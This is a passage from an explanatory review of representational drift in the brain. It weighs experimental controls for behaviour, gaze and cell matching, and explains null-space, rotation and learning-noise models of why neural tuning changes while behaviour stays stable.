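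The visual cortex recordings of Marks and Goard provide a further check for wrongly matched neurons. Of their orientation-tuned neurons, 96% had the same or an adjacent preferred orientation weeks later. Mice lack clear columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation, so a wrong match should have a preference that close by chance only about a quarter of the time (three orientations out of twelve). Even if all of the remaining 4% were wrong matches, only about 5% of these neurons would have been wrongly matched in total. Matching errors would also affect every stimulus, disrupting the responses to gratings as much as the responses to the movie, but only the movie responses drifted substantially.

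Electrodes can also slip and pick up different cells. According to The Transmitter, many scientists dismissed drift as experimental error such as this when several teams first reported it nearly two decades ago. Slippage cannot explain everything that Schoonover and colleagues found in the olfactory cortex. A slipping electrode would affect responses to all odours alike, but responses to odours the mice smelled daily drifted more slowly than responses to unfamiliar ones in the same neurons.

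### Changes in arousal and running

Most neurons in the mouse visual cortex fire more when the animal is alert, which experimenters judge from the width of its pupil, and many change their activity when it runs. If a mouse is more alert in the second of two recordings, its neurons will respond differently to the same movie.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, tested how much changes in behaviour contribute to apparent drift. They used the Allen Institute's electrical recordings, part of the collection in which Deitch and colleagues had reported drift. The mice watched a 30-second movie repeatedly in two blocks more than an hour apart. Sadeh and Clopath correlated the second-by-second activity of the recorded visual cortex neurons between every pair of showings. The correlation tended to be lowest between showings in which the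 mouse's pupil width differed most. They concluded that behaviour explained a significant fraction of what other researchers might call drift in these recordings.

They compared two ways in which arousal might act on a neuron. In the first, arousal scales the neuron's response to the movie, like a volume control. If *S* is the response to the movie, *g* is a factor that depends on arousal and *N* is noise, then

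activity = *g* × *S* + *N*.

In the second, arousal adds a contribution *B* of its own, whatever is on the screen:

activity = *S* + *B* + *N*.

If arousal scaled neurons' responses to the movie, it should most affect the neurons that respond most reliably. Sadeh and Clopath found no such relationship, which favours the second model. Each neuron has its own *B*, so a change in arousal alters the pattern of activity across the population even if every *S* stays the same. If the experimenter ignores arousal, this will look like a change in how the neurons represent the movie.

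Neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, hardly responded to the movie in any consistent way, yet the similarity of their activity also dropped between the two blocks. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't prove that a representation of the movie has changed.

The journal *eLife* published the reviews with the paper. One reviewer was Yaniv Ziv, whose group had reported drift both in the hippocampus and in the Allen recordings. He asked whether Sadeh and Clopath meant that drift is an artefact of behaviour, or that behaviour and the passage of time both contribute. These claims have different implications and need different evidence. The two blocks of movies differed in both behaviour and time, so a simple comparison of the blocks could not separate the two effects.

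Ziv also pointed out that researchers need at least three time points to show that a change is gradual. The same applies to behaviour. Random day-to-day variation in a mouse's alertness would act like any other noise, so a change in behaviour could be mistaken for drift only if it continued in one direction.

Sadeh and Clopath replied that they had never meant to claim that behaviour was the only source of drift. They added a comparison between mice, which showed that where pupil width changed little between the blocks, the neurons' responses also changed little, even though just as much time had passed. This is good evidence that behaviour matters more than time over an hour or so, although the relationship was weaker in one of the two datasets. Ziv had suggested fitting a statistical model to separate the effects of time, pupil size and running. Sadeh and Clopath answered that they had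 not found this easy or informative, because behaviour affects neurons in complex and nonlinear ways. Their "significant fraction" therefore does not estimate how much drift would remain if behaviour were constant.

The recordings also cover only a single day, and Sadeh and Clopath say that slow learning and changes within the circuit may still contribute to drift over days and weeks. There is some evidence that behaviour matters over this longer period too. Sadeh and Clopath note that in Marks and Goard's experiment, larger decreases in pupil size over time went with more drift, for both gratings and the movie. Small changes in movement also accompanied some of the drift in the lever-pressing rats.

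Other cortical experiments have found drift over weeks that these changes do not seem to explain. In the parietal cortex, Driscoll and colleagues included running in their model of each neuron and still found that its relationship to the task changed. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports a more direct test, in which researchers imaged neurons in six mice on 12 to 15 days over about a month. A typical neuron's preferred orientation shifted by about 0.3 degrees per day. It also differed slightly between running and stationary trials, but by too little to explain the shift over several days. The researchers then estimated how much changes in running and arousal could have affected each neuron. When they excluded the half of the shifts most exposed to these changes, the drift was much the same.

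This is strong evidence that some drift in the visual cortex has another cause. But the researchers chose a property that running barely affects, and they found little drift in it. The result provides little evidence about how strongly neurons respond, and Sadeh and Clopath found that behaviour has a large effect on response strength.

### Looking at the same picture differently

A mouse can be equally alert on two days and still look at different parts of the screen. When the eye moves, a different part of the picture falls on each neuron's receptive field. Sadeh and Clopath found signs of this in the Allen recordings, where shifts in average pupil position correlated with changes in the neurons' average activity in many sessions.

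The July 2026 preprint *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* examines whether changes in how people look at images build up over weeks. Fourteen adults looked freely at photographs for five seconds each while a camera tracked their eyes. Each participant attended six sessions over an average of three weeks and saw 80 of the photographs in every session.

For each photograph and session, the researchers mapped where the person's gaze had rested. They measured the difference between two maps as the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if the gaze were piles of earth to be moved across the picture. The maps became more different as the number of sessions between them increased. This trend was statistically reliable but very small, and the number of sessions accounted for only 0.12% of the variation in how different the maps were. People also looked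 at a narrower range of places as the pictures became familiar.

The researchers then asked whether changes this small could affect a visual system. They dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had looked at less and fed the results into CORnet-S, an artificial network whose layers they treat as stand-ins for four visual areas of the primate brain. Although the network's weights never changed, its responses to the same photograph differed more in all four model areas when more sessions separated the two gaze maps used to dim it.

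The study shows that changes in gaze can produce something like drift, but it does not estimate how much of the drift in the brain they cause, because the researchers recorded no neurons. The effect could be larger in a real visual cortex than in the simulation, because an eye movement shifts the whole picture across the neurons' receptive fields, whereas the simulation only dimmed parts of it. It could also be smaller if the brain compensates for eye movements. The human results also do not transfer easily to mice, which have no fovea, the small area of sharp vision that people point at whatever interests them.

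Changes in gaze would help explain why responses to movies drift more than responses to gratings, because a film scene looks more different than a pattern of stripes when the mouse moves its eyes. In people, however, drift does not seem to depend on getting used to particular pictures. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of people who saw thousands of images over more than 30 sessions, with no image appearing more than three times. Because the images differed from session to session, they used a model that predicts responses from image content to test whether the relationship between images and responses changed. They still found drift. However, a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so this is not evidence about any single neuron. People's general viewing habits might also have changed over the sessions.

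Sadeh and Clopath suggest that changes in sniffing might also contribute to the drift in the olfactory cortex. Schoonover and colleagues still found drift when they used only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, so differences in later sniffs can't explain that drift. But a mouse might also take a weaker first sniff as it loses interest.

### Keeping the surroundings constant

Another approach is to make every session as similar as possible and see whether the drift shrinks. The most careful attempt is the experiment from Northwestern University and the University of Illinois mentioned earlier (Climer, Davoudi, Oh and colleagues, 2025, *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*). It was done in the mouse hippocampus, not the cortex.

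The mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual maze, so the researchers could measure running speed precisely and show the same scenes in every session. A cone over each mouse's nose delivered identical smells (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds*). The set of active neurons still changed gradually. According to Climer and colleagues, differences in the surroundings or in behaviour "do not detectably change drift rate". A cell's excitability, or how readily it fires, best predicted its stability, with more excitable cells drifting less.

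Controlling smells and variations in running in virtual reality did not noticeably slow hippocampal drift, so these factors probably did not cause most of the drift seen earlier. A small effect could still have gone undetected. The mouse can also look at different parts of the screen, even though virtual reality controls what is shown there.

GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, a region upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly explored familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. Poor cell matching or a shifting microscope can't easily explain this, because inhibiting cells in another region should not make the software better at recognising neurons. However, this result also comes from the hippocampus, and the cortex has different inputs and may drift for different reasons.

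Scientific opinion has moved towards accepting drift, and by the end of the Janelia meeting nobody was still sure that it was an artefact. Some attendees had voted that drift was an unavoidable side effect of learning, and others that it was a way of encoding information. These votes are not evidence about neurons, and scientists who doubt that drift exists are probably less likely to attend a four-day meeting about it.

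### How much drift is left?

No experiment described here applied all of these controls to the same cortical neurons, so there is no single estimate of how much drift would remain after all of them. In the visual cortex, the shift in preferred orientation remains after controlling for running and arousal, but nobody has shown how much of the larger drift in responses to movies would remain after controlling for gaze. In the parietal cortex, changes in tuning remain in a model that accounts for running but not for eye movements or posture. In the olfactory cortex, electrode error cannot explain why responses to unfamiliar odours drift faster than responses to familiar ones, but sniffing may explain some of the drift. The best evidence for drift under constant conditions comes from the hippocampus, which is not one of the cortex's sensory areas.

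An experiment to measure the remainder would record the same cortical neurons over many sessions, together with the mouse's running, pupil size, gaze, whisking and posture. For each pair of sessions, the researchers could then fit an equation such as

similarity = *a* − *b* × (days apart) − *c* × (difference in behaviour).

Here *c* measures the effect of behaviour, and *b* measures the similarity lost per day between sessions in which the animal behaved the same way. Sadeh and Clopath's experience suggests that a real analysis would need a more complicated term for behaviour, but the principle is the same.

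The equation can separate *b* from *c* only if behaviour and time do not change together. If a mouse becomes steadily calmer over a month, sessions further apart in time will also differ more in behaviour. The experimenters would therefore need to vary the animal's state within each day, for example by recording it both running and at rest, to compare similar states across long intervals. They could also move the picture to follow the eye, keeping the same part of it on each neuron's receptive field, and show gratings in every session to check the cell matching. Even then, *b* would include the effects of any gradual change in behaviour they had not measured.

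## How can the units change while the output stays the same?

A brain area or a layer of an artificial network usually has far more units than outputs. Many patterns of activity therefore give the same output, and the units can move between these patterns without affecting behaviour. In the control of the arm, for example, millions of neurons in the motor areas of the cortex ultimately drive about thirty muscles (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018, *Constraints on neural redundancy*). How far the units can change depends on whether the readout must stay fixed or can change with them.

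### Four units and a fixed readout

Suppose a downstream neuron's output is the weighted sum of four units' activity, with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. At first, only unit 1 responds to stimulus A and only unit 3 responds to stimulus B, but later the responses move to other units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | |
| A, at first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
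| B, at first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A, after one move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B, after one move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A, after a second move | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

After the first move, all four units have changed their tuning, and a label such as "unit 1 means A" is now false. The outputs are the same because each response has moved between two units with equal weights. Then the response to A moves to unit 3, which has a weight of −1. Both stimuli now give −1, so the readout can no longer distinguish them. The information is still there, since different units respond to A and B, and changing the weight of unit 3 to +1 would restore both outputs.

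The first move changed the response to A by (−1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying these numbers by the weights and adding the results gives zero. The *null space* of a readout is the set of all changes for which this sum is zero. The second move changed the response to A by (0, −1, 1, 0), for which the sum is −2, so the output fell by 2. Null-space changes need not be swaps. For example, units 1 and 3 can both become more active by the same amount. With four units and one output, three independent directions of change leave the output unchanged. With *N* units and *K* independent outputs, there are *N* − *K* such directions.

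The null space depends on the readout as well as the population, so drift that is harmless for one downstream neuron can disrupt another. If a second downstream neuron reads the same four units with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, A's first move flips that neuron's output from +1 to −1.

Experimenters rarely know the brain's readout, so they cannot calculate its null space. Hennig and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the readout themselves. Three macaques moved a cursor using the activity of 85 to 94 units recorded in the motor cortex, and the experimenters set the rule that converted this activity into cursor velocity. Of the ten dimensions in which the units' shared activity varied most, two moved the cursor and the other eight had no effect on it.

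The distribution of activity in those eight dimensions depended on the activity that was moving the cursor at the time. The monkeys also didn't settle on the patterns that needed the fewest spikes. Predictions that assumed they did had an error of 73%, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% a complete mismatch. The experiment compared activity within sessions, so it did not measure drift over weeks. But it suggests that *N* − *K* overstates the freedom a real circuit has, because the circuit's wiring may tie activity that doesn't affect the output to activity that does.

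In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) model drift under a fixed readout and show that some changes in a circuit would not appear as drift. A neuron's incoming weights can change in ways that cancel out, leaving its total input the same. Its input can also change without affecting its activity, because a neuron well below its firing threshold stays silent if its input rises a little. A recording shows drift only when activity itself changes, within the null space of the readout. Stable tuning is therefore weak evidence that the synapses behind it are stable. In their model, the null space available for a given input shrinks by one dimension each time another neuron falls silent or reaches its maximum rate, because that neuron's activity no longer follows small changes in its input.

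### Changing the units and the readout together

The units have more freedom if the readout can change too. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, in which each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. If *x* is the input, *W*₁ the table of weights into the hidden layer and *W*₂ the table of weights out of it, then

output = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

Let *Q* be any invertible transformation, meaning one that another transformation, *Q*⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The output becomes

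*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

which is the same as before for every possible input. The activity of the hidden units, however, has changed from *W*₁*x* to *QW*₁*x*.

Suppose two hidden units have readout weights (1, −1). Stimulus A produces the activity (1, 0) and stimulus B produces (0, 1), so the outputs are +1 and −1. Let *Q* rotate the activity by 90 degrees anticlockwise. A then produces (0, 1) and B produces (−1, 0), where a negative number means activity below a baseline. Unit 1 has changed from responding to A to responding negatively to B, and unit 2 has changed from responding to B to responding to A. The old readout gives −1 for both stimuli, so it no longer distinguishes them. The new readout, *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, has weights (1, 1) and again gives +1 for A and −1 for B.

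After a 45-degree rotation, each unit responds to both stimuli. A produces about (0.71, 0.71) and B about (−0.71, 0.71), and the matching readout has weights of about (1.41, 0). Unit 2 now responds equally to A and B, but its readout weight is zero, so ablating it would not change the output. Before the rotation, the same ablation would have removed the network's response to B. The function this network computes therefore does not determine what a unit responds to or whether the output depends on that unit.

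A rotation preserves the representational geometry, because it keeps the distances and angles between the population's responses the same. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains why tuning can still change. A neuron's tuning is the projection of all the response patterns onto that neuron's axis in the space of population activity. Rotating the patterns changes these projections but not the shape the patterns form. Some rotations only swap tuning curves between neurons, but most produce a substantially different set of curves. Other choices of *Q* change the geometry. For example, if *Q* doubles the activity of unit 1, halving that unit's outgoing weight keeps the output the same, but the distances between responses change.

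### Which kinds of drift does a fixed readout survive?

A fixed readout gives the same output if drift changes population activity only within the readout's null space, the set of directions that don't affect its output. A population code can also remain stable while its units change if drift preserves the code's geometry, but this is a different condition.

In the four-unit example, suppose the activity of units 1 and 3 rises by 3 for both stimuli. A then produces (4, 0, 3, 0) and B produces (3, 0, 4, 0). The original readout still gives +1 and −1, but the geometry has changed a great deal, because the angle between the two responses has fallen from 90 degrees to about 16. The 90-degree rotation, in contrast, kept the geometry intact but made the old readout fail.

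Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, note that rotation can completely reorganise what single neurons encode without affecting behaviour. In a network with a readout like the one above, this holds only if the readout weights change to match. Peters and colleagues could align most of the activity from different sessions by rotating it, and they cite earlier work in which drift within single brain regions also resembled rotation. Such findings show that the relations between responses persist, but a downstream neuron with fixed weights could still lose the information.

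If drift is random, most of it falls in the null space of a small set of outputs. With 1,000 neurons and ten independent outputs, on average 99% of a random change (measured by its squared size) doesn't affect the outputs. The remaining 1% can still accumulate. Micou and O'Leary (2026) point out in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that a fixed readout therefore eventually does no better than chance if independent changes keep building up. Drift in the parietal cortex is not purely random, but Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) found in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* that a substantial part of it still falls outside the null space of any fixed linear readout.

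Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, simulated drift in a two-layer linear network with 16 hidden units. They repeatedly made small random changes to the weights, each time bringing the network back to a solution of the same task. The network kept producing the right output, but a decoder fitted to the hidden activity at the start soon became inaccurate.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a similar simulation in which a network keeps learning while its weights undergo small random changes. Its performance stays good because the readout weights continually realign with the hidden layer. When the researchers froze the readout and let the hidden weights drift without a learning signal, performance fell significantly. The frozen readout may not explain the whole fall, because removing the learning signal also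 removed a limit on how the hidden weights could drift.

An experimenter's decoder can fail without the brain's own readout failing. In the four-unit example, a decoder with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) works perfectly at first because units 2 and 4 are silent. After the first move, it gives zero for both stimuli, while the original readout still works. Rule and colleagues similarly warn that a decoder fitted to a single day of recordings may miss a combination of neurons that stays informative for longer.

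### Why nonlinear units cannot usually rotate

Neurons in the brain, and most hidden neurons in artificial networks, are not linear. Many artificial networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero if its summed input is negative and otherwise outputs the sum. If the two-unit network applies a ReLU after the 90-degree rotation, B's activity changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). Every strength of B then produces the same hidden activity as no stimulus. Before the rotation, doubling the strength of B would have doubled the output to −2, but now no change to the outgoing weights can restore that relationship.

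Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations a nonlinearity leaves usable. If *σ* is the function that each unit applies separately to its summed input and *h* is the list of those sums, they looked for invertible transformations *M* with a matching transformation *M*′ such that

*σ*(*Mh*) = *M*′*σ*(*h*) for every *h*.

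If *M*′ exists, the next layer can undo *M*′ and keep the network's output the same. For linear units, *M* can be any invertible matrix. For ReLUs, *M* can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights compensates. For sigmoids, which are S-shaped functions with outputs between 0 and 1, *M* can only reorder the units, because doubling the input does not double the output.

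Reordering the units in a layer leaves the output unchanged because they all apply the same function. If two hidden neurons swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, each does what the other did before, and the output is the same for every input. A layer of four units has 24 equivalent orders, and a layer of ten has more than three million. A hidden neuron's position in the layer therefore has no meaning of its own. But this equivalence does not show that training, or drift in a brain, would ever move a network from one order to another.

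Godfrey and colleagues tested their result by training a small image-recognition network and transforming one of its layers. They either reordered and rescaled the layer's channels (the groups of hidden neurons that apply the same filter) or applied a random rotation. They then froze that layer and the earlier ones, and retrained only the later layers. The network recovered its accuracy much better after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation.

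This gives individual units a special status that they lack in a linear network. Earlier researchers found that single hidden neurons were easier to interpret than random combinations. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the activity in three image-recognition networks and counted how many of the resulting directions matched a recognisable concept. The count fell in an ordinary network, but not in two networks with no nonlinearity at the point of measurement. Whether it is better to assign meanings to single neurons or to combinations of them may therefore depend on the function that the neurons apply.

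The restriction on rotation is exact only if the output must stay the same for every possible input. An animal in an experiment encounters a limited set of inputs, and its behaviour may tolerate small changes in the output. The rotation that Peters and colleagues fitted to activity at 36 places in a maze therefore does not contradict the restriction.

Braun and colleagues show that a network's hidden responses to a limited set of inputs can change greatly without changing how it classifies them. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that its hidden responses to 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

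### What can representational geometry reveal about function?

If many kinds of hidden activity can produce the same output, the geometry of that activity may reveal little about what the network does. Braun and colleagues examined this in two-layer linear networks, where they could describe every set of weights that solves a task as well as possible. One task was to place 16 items in a hierarchy, where a pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable.

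Some solutions allow almost any geometry. The hidden responses to the 16 items could even form the outline of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the hierarchy. This is possible because *Q* can stretch the hidden responses as well as rotate them, and because the hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task as long as the outgoing weights cancel it.

Other solutions fix the geometry up to rotation or reflection, including those that minimize the total squared weights and those that minimize the sum of squared hidden activity and squared outgoing weights. In the second kind, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden responses, but individual units' activity looks arbitrary because the responses can still rotate. A network's task can therefore determine its geometry without determining the tuning of any unit.

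Braun and colleagues then asked whether noise would favour either kind of solution. A chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows why the location of the noise matters. Suppose the chain should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The incoming and outgoing weights could both be 1, or they could be 10 and 0.1. A small error *e* in the input changes the output by *e* in both cases, since only the product of the weights matters. The same error in the outgoing weight changes the output by *e* with the balanced weights but by 10*e* with the unbalanced ones. In the incoming weight, it changes the output by *e* and 0.1*e* respectively. If both weights are noisy, the average squared error is about fifty times as large in the unbalanced chain.

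The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions that keep both the hidden activity and the outgoing weights small, and in these solutions the hidden activity has a fixed geometry. Robustness to noise in the input constrains only the overall relationship between input and output, so the geometry is almost arbitrary. Good performance on new data does not fix the geometry either.

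The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found broadly similar results when they tested nonlinear networks on the digit task. They expanded trained ReLU networks without changing their output, for example by adding hidden neurons with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones. When noise was added to the weights, most of the expanded networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplicating every neuron did less harm, because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

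These results limit what researchers can infer from comparing geometries. When Braun and colleagues let the weights of two networks move among the unconstrained solutions, the similarity between their geometries fluctuated unpredictably, even if both networks computed the same function. Two constrained solutions for the same function could also have different geometries, if one minimised total squared weights and the other minimised hidden activity and outgoing weights. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden activity can have opposite outputs if every outgoing weight in one has the reverse sign in the other.

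In the visual cortex, the relations between population responses stayed stable, as they would if noisy synapses favoured solutions with a fixed geometry. This stability is not strong evidence for that explanation, because similar stimuli may produce similar responses whatever the area does with them. In the olfactory cortex, the similarities between responses to different odours drifted, but this alone does not mean that the area's contribution to behaviour changed. To infer function from geometry, researchers also need evidence about the readout, such as recordings of downstream neurons or the effects of silencing part of the population.

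## What makes tuning drift?

A population with more neurons than outputs can change without affecting behaviour, but this doesn't explain why it changes. Some researchers attribute drift to random changes in synapses, others to learning that continues after performance has levelled off, and others to the storage of new memories. These causes can all operate at once. Most of the evidence comes from building one of them into a model and checking whether the model drifts as the brain does, which is a weaker test than changing the cause in an animal.

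### Synapses that change by chance

Synapses, the connections between neurons, grow, shrink and disappear even when an animal is learning nothing in particular. Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, tested whether this turnover could explain the drift that Schoonover and colleagues found in the piriform cortex. They started from measurements in the mouse auditory cortex of spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit. Spines change size over days to months, and large ones change by larger amounts. In the model, the strength *J* of each synapse therefore follows

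d*J*/d*t* = *ω*(*μ* − *J*) + *σJξ*(*t*).

The first term pulls the synapse back towards an average strength *μ*, at a rate set by *ω*. The second pushes it up or down at random, where *ξ*(*t*) is noise and *σ* sets the size of the noise. Because the noise is multiplied by the synapse's strength *J*, the same random push moves a synapse of strength 2 ten times as far as one of strength 0.2. Over time this produces many weak synapses and a few strong ones, as in real brains. Individual synapses keep changing strength while the overall distribution stays the same, which explains how neurons can change their responses while the share that respond to an odour stays constant.

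Morales and colleagues put this rule into a simulated olfactory bulb and piriform cortex and repeated the 32-day experiment. The population's response to an odour turned by an average of 1.3 degrees per day, as in the mice, and the similarities between responses to different odours also changed. The matching speed is not strong evidence by itself, because *ω* and *σ* determine how fast the synapses change. The model drifted less than the mice by another measure, with responses on one day accounting for 35% of the variation in responses 32 days later, compared with 8% in the mice.

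Random turnover alone would affect familiar and unfamiliar odours equally, so it doesn't explain why responses to familiar odours drift more slowly. Morales and colleagues therefore added a learning rule to their model that changes a synapse according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it connects. At each presentation of a familiar odour, this rule partly reversed the random changes since the previous one. Responses to odours presented daily then rotated by 0.58 degrees per day, compared with 1.1 degrees for unfamiliar odours.

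Drift might not require synapses to change. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* models neurons that become more or less excitable over time, which makes them drop in and out of the active population and shift their preferences. Each neuron's preference stays near a fixed value, however, whereas random synaptic change could eventually reverse it. The model fits the findings that neurons in the parietal cortex seldom reversed their preference between two types of trial, and that excitability was the best predictor of a cell's stability in the hippocampus. It fits the olfactory cortex less well, because hardly any of the original response pattern seems to survive there.

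### Learning that never settles

If many sets of weights solve a task equally well, a network that keeps learning can wander from one to another. Qin and colleagues (2023) studied this in a network that strengthened some connections between neurons that were active together (Hebbian learning) and weakened others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) describes how noise in the weight changes made that network wander randomly among good solutions. The network's objective was to give similar responses to similar inputs, so the responses rotated together and kept their geometry. That fits the visual cortex better than the piriform cortex, where the geometry changed. Morales and colleagues suggest that a stable geometry matters more for places or orientations, which have a natural arrangement, than for odours,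 which may only need to be distinguishable.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov showed that a network can drift without added noise. They used stochastic gradient descent to train a two-layer linear network to reproduce its input. This method adjusts the weights slightly after each randomly drawn example to reduce the error on that example. They also penalized large weights, so the equally good solutions differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer.

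One can picture these solutions as the level floor of a valley. Each example pushes the weights a little way up the side, and further learning pulls them back down, but nothing pulls them back along the floor. In this network, an example moves the weights along the floor only when earlier examples have already pushed them up the side. Small random movements along the floor then add up. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the rate of drift is

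*D* = *η*³*γ*⁴(*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / 16(1 − *γ*).

*D* is half the average squared angle, in radians, by which the hidden response to a stimulus turns at each training step. *η* is the learning rate, or step size, *γ* is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and *n* is the number of input dimensions. Two of the three powers of *η* come from squaring the distance moved, and the third comes from larger steps pushing the weights further up the side. Doubling the learning rate therefore multiplies *D* by eight.

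This kind of drift can be extremely slow. With *η* = 0.005, *γ* = 0.04 and *n* = 10, values that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used in their simulations, a response would need about seven billion steps to turn by a typical 10 degrees. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for the brain, so the formula can't predict drift in degrees per day. But it can predict how drift in the response to one stimulus compares with drift in the response to another.

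Suppose one stimulus appears on a fraction *α* of the steps and random stimuli appear on the rest. If *α* is small and *n* is large, the drift rate is proportional to 1 + 7*α*/4 for the frequent stimulus and 1 + 3*α* for the others. At *α* = 0.1, the representation of the frequent stimulus therefore drifts about 10% more slowly. At *α* = 0.5, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula for larger fractions gives a rate less than half that of the others. They note that slower drift for frequent stimuli agrees with findings for familiar odours in the piriform cortex. Researchers have since tested the same prediction in a language model, as a later section describes.

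The agreement is only partial. Both rates rise as *α* increases, so the frequent stimulus drifts more slowly than the others but faster than it would if all the stimuli were equally common. In the mice, daily exposure seems to have slowed drift in absolute terms, although that comparison is between different groups of animals. Morales and colleagues' model also predicts slower drift for frequent odours, so this finding cannot show whether the noise comes from the synapses or from the examples.

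The effect of irrelevant stimuli on drift might help distinguish these explanations. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that learn to represent some features of their input and ignore the rest. In one such network, once training is complete, an input with only relevant features doesn't change the weights because the network already represents it correctly, and an input with only irrelevant features doesn't change them because it produces no output. An input that mixes the two does change the weights, which gradually rotates the responses to the relevant features. Drift therefore speeds up as the irrelevant features become more variable or more numerous. Pashakhanloo found this with two Hebbian rules and with gradient descent, and reports that drift from random synaptic noise should behave differently.

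An experimenter could test this by keeping the task the same while varying the sights and smells the animal has to ignore. The closest evidence so far is the virtual-reality study of the hippocampus, in which controlling the surroundings did not detectably change the rate of drift. This counts slightly against the theory, but the mice still encountered plenty of irrelevant stimuli between sessions.

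Micou and O'Leary found that drift in the parietal and visual cortex doesn't follow a Gaussian random walk, in which change builds up through many small steps. Some cells change abruptly, so a model that predicts only smooth change is incomplete. Small synaptic changes could still cause these abrupt changes, since a neuron just below its firing threshold can become active after a slight increase in its input.

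### A slow trend towards sparser activity

Networks with different weights can perform a task equally well but differ in how much small weight changes harm their performance. Noise tends to move a network towards weights where such changes do less harm. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) argue in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* that this gives drift a direction for a time.

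In one study, researchers trained a network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next. Many of its hidden neurons became tuned to position, much like place cells. The researchers kept training the network, with random noise added to the weights, long after the error had levelled off. Fewer and fewer hidden neurons stayed active, but those that did carried more information about position. In a network of ReLU units, silent units widen the region of weights where error is low. A unit that is silent for every input contributes nothing to the output, so small changes in its weights don't affect performance.

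Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks and learning rules, and nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow movement in one direction. Without noise, ordinary gradient descent produced no further change once the network had learned the task. They also reran Qin and colleagues' network and found that its activity grew sparser before the undirected wandering described in the original study. Ratzon and colleagues propose that learning has three overlapping phases: the network learns the task, its activity slowly becomes sparser, and then its tuning keeps changing while its overall statistics stay the same.

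The theory therefore predicts a trend early in an animal's experience of an environment. Ratzon and colleagues found such a trend in four hippocampal datasets from mice that had spent little or no time in the environment before recording began. The number or share of active cells or place cells fell, and the information each cell carried about position rose. Fading novelty could also contribute, since neurons often respond less as a stimulus becomes familiar.

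In the parietal and olfactory cortex, the share of responsive neurons stayed constant. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that most studies of drift miss the trend because the animals already know the environment well. If so, recordings from experienced animals can't distinguish their theory from one without a directed phase. A fairer test would follow the same cortical neurons from the animal's first exposure to the environment until the trend stopped.

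### Experience that steers drift

If random synaptic change were the only cause, what an animal saw or heard should not influence the direction of drift. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* tested this by fitting mice for 28 days with goggles whose cylindrical lenses blurred all but one orientation. The researchers measured the preferred orientation of 414 neurons before and after. On average, preferences moved towards the orientation the mice could still see.

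The neurons' preferred orientations changed about as much as they would have with normal vision, and the size of the change was unrelated to a neuron's initial distance from the visible orientation. The average movement towards the visible orientation remained when the researchers shuffled the sizes of the changes among neurons, but disappeared when they shuffled the directions. Experience therefore affected the direction of the changes but had little effect on their size.

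These changes followed a large alteration to the animals' vision, so many researchers would call them experience-dependent plasticity, and reserve "drift" for changes under constant conditions. The researchers use "drift" for both because they think that the same synaptic processes are responsible. Their model changes each weight by

Δ*w* = *ρ*(*w*)(*kH* + *ξ*),

where *H* is the Hebbian change caused by visual activity, *k* sets its strength, and *ξ* is random change. The factor *ρ*(*w*) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones. With normal vision, the model saw all orientations equally often and the Hebbian changes held the neurons' preferences in place against the random ones. With a single orientation, they pulled preferences towards it. The model fitted best when the random part was larger than the Hebbian part.

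The mice had largely regained their original range of preferences after three weeks of normal vision, but the model had not done so after 1,000 simulated days. The researchers suggest that some synapses hardly change and help restore a neuron's original tuning.

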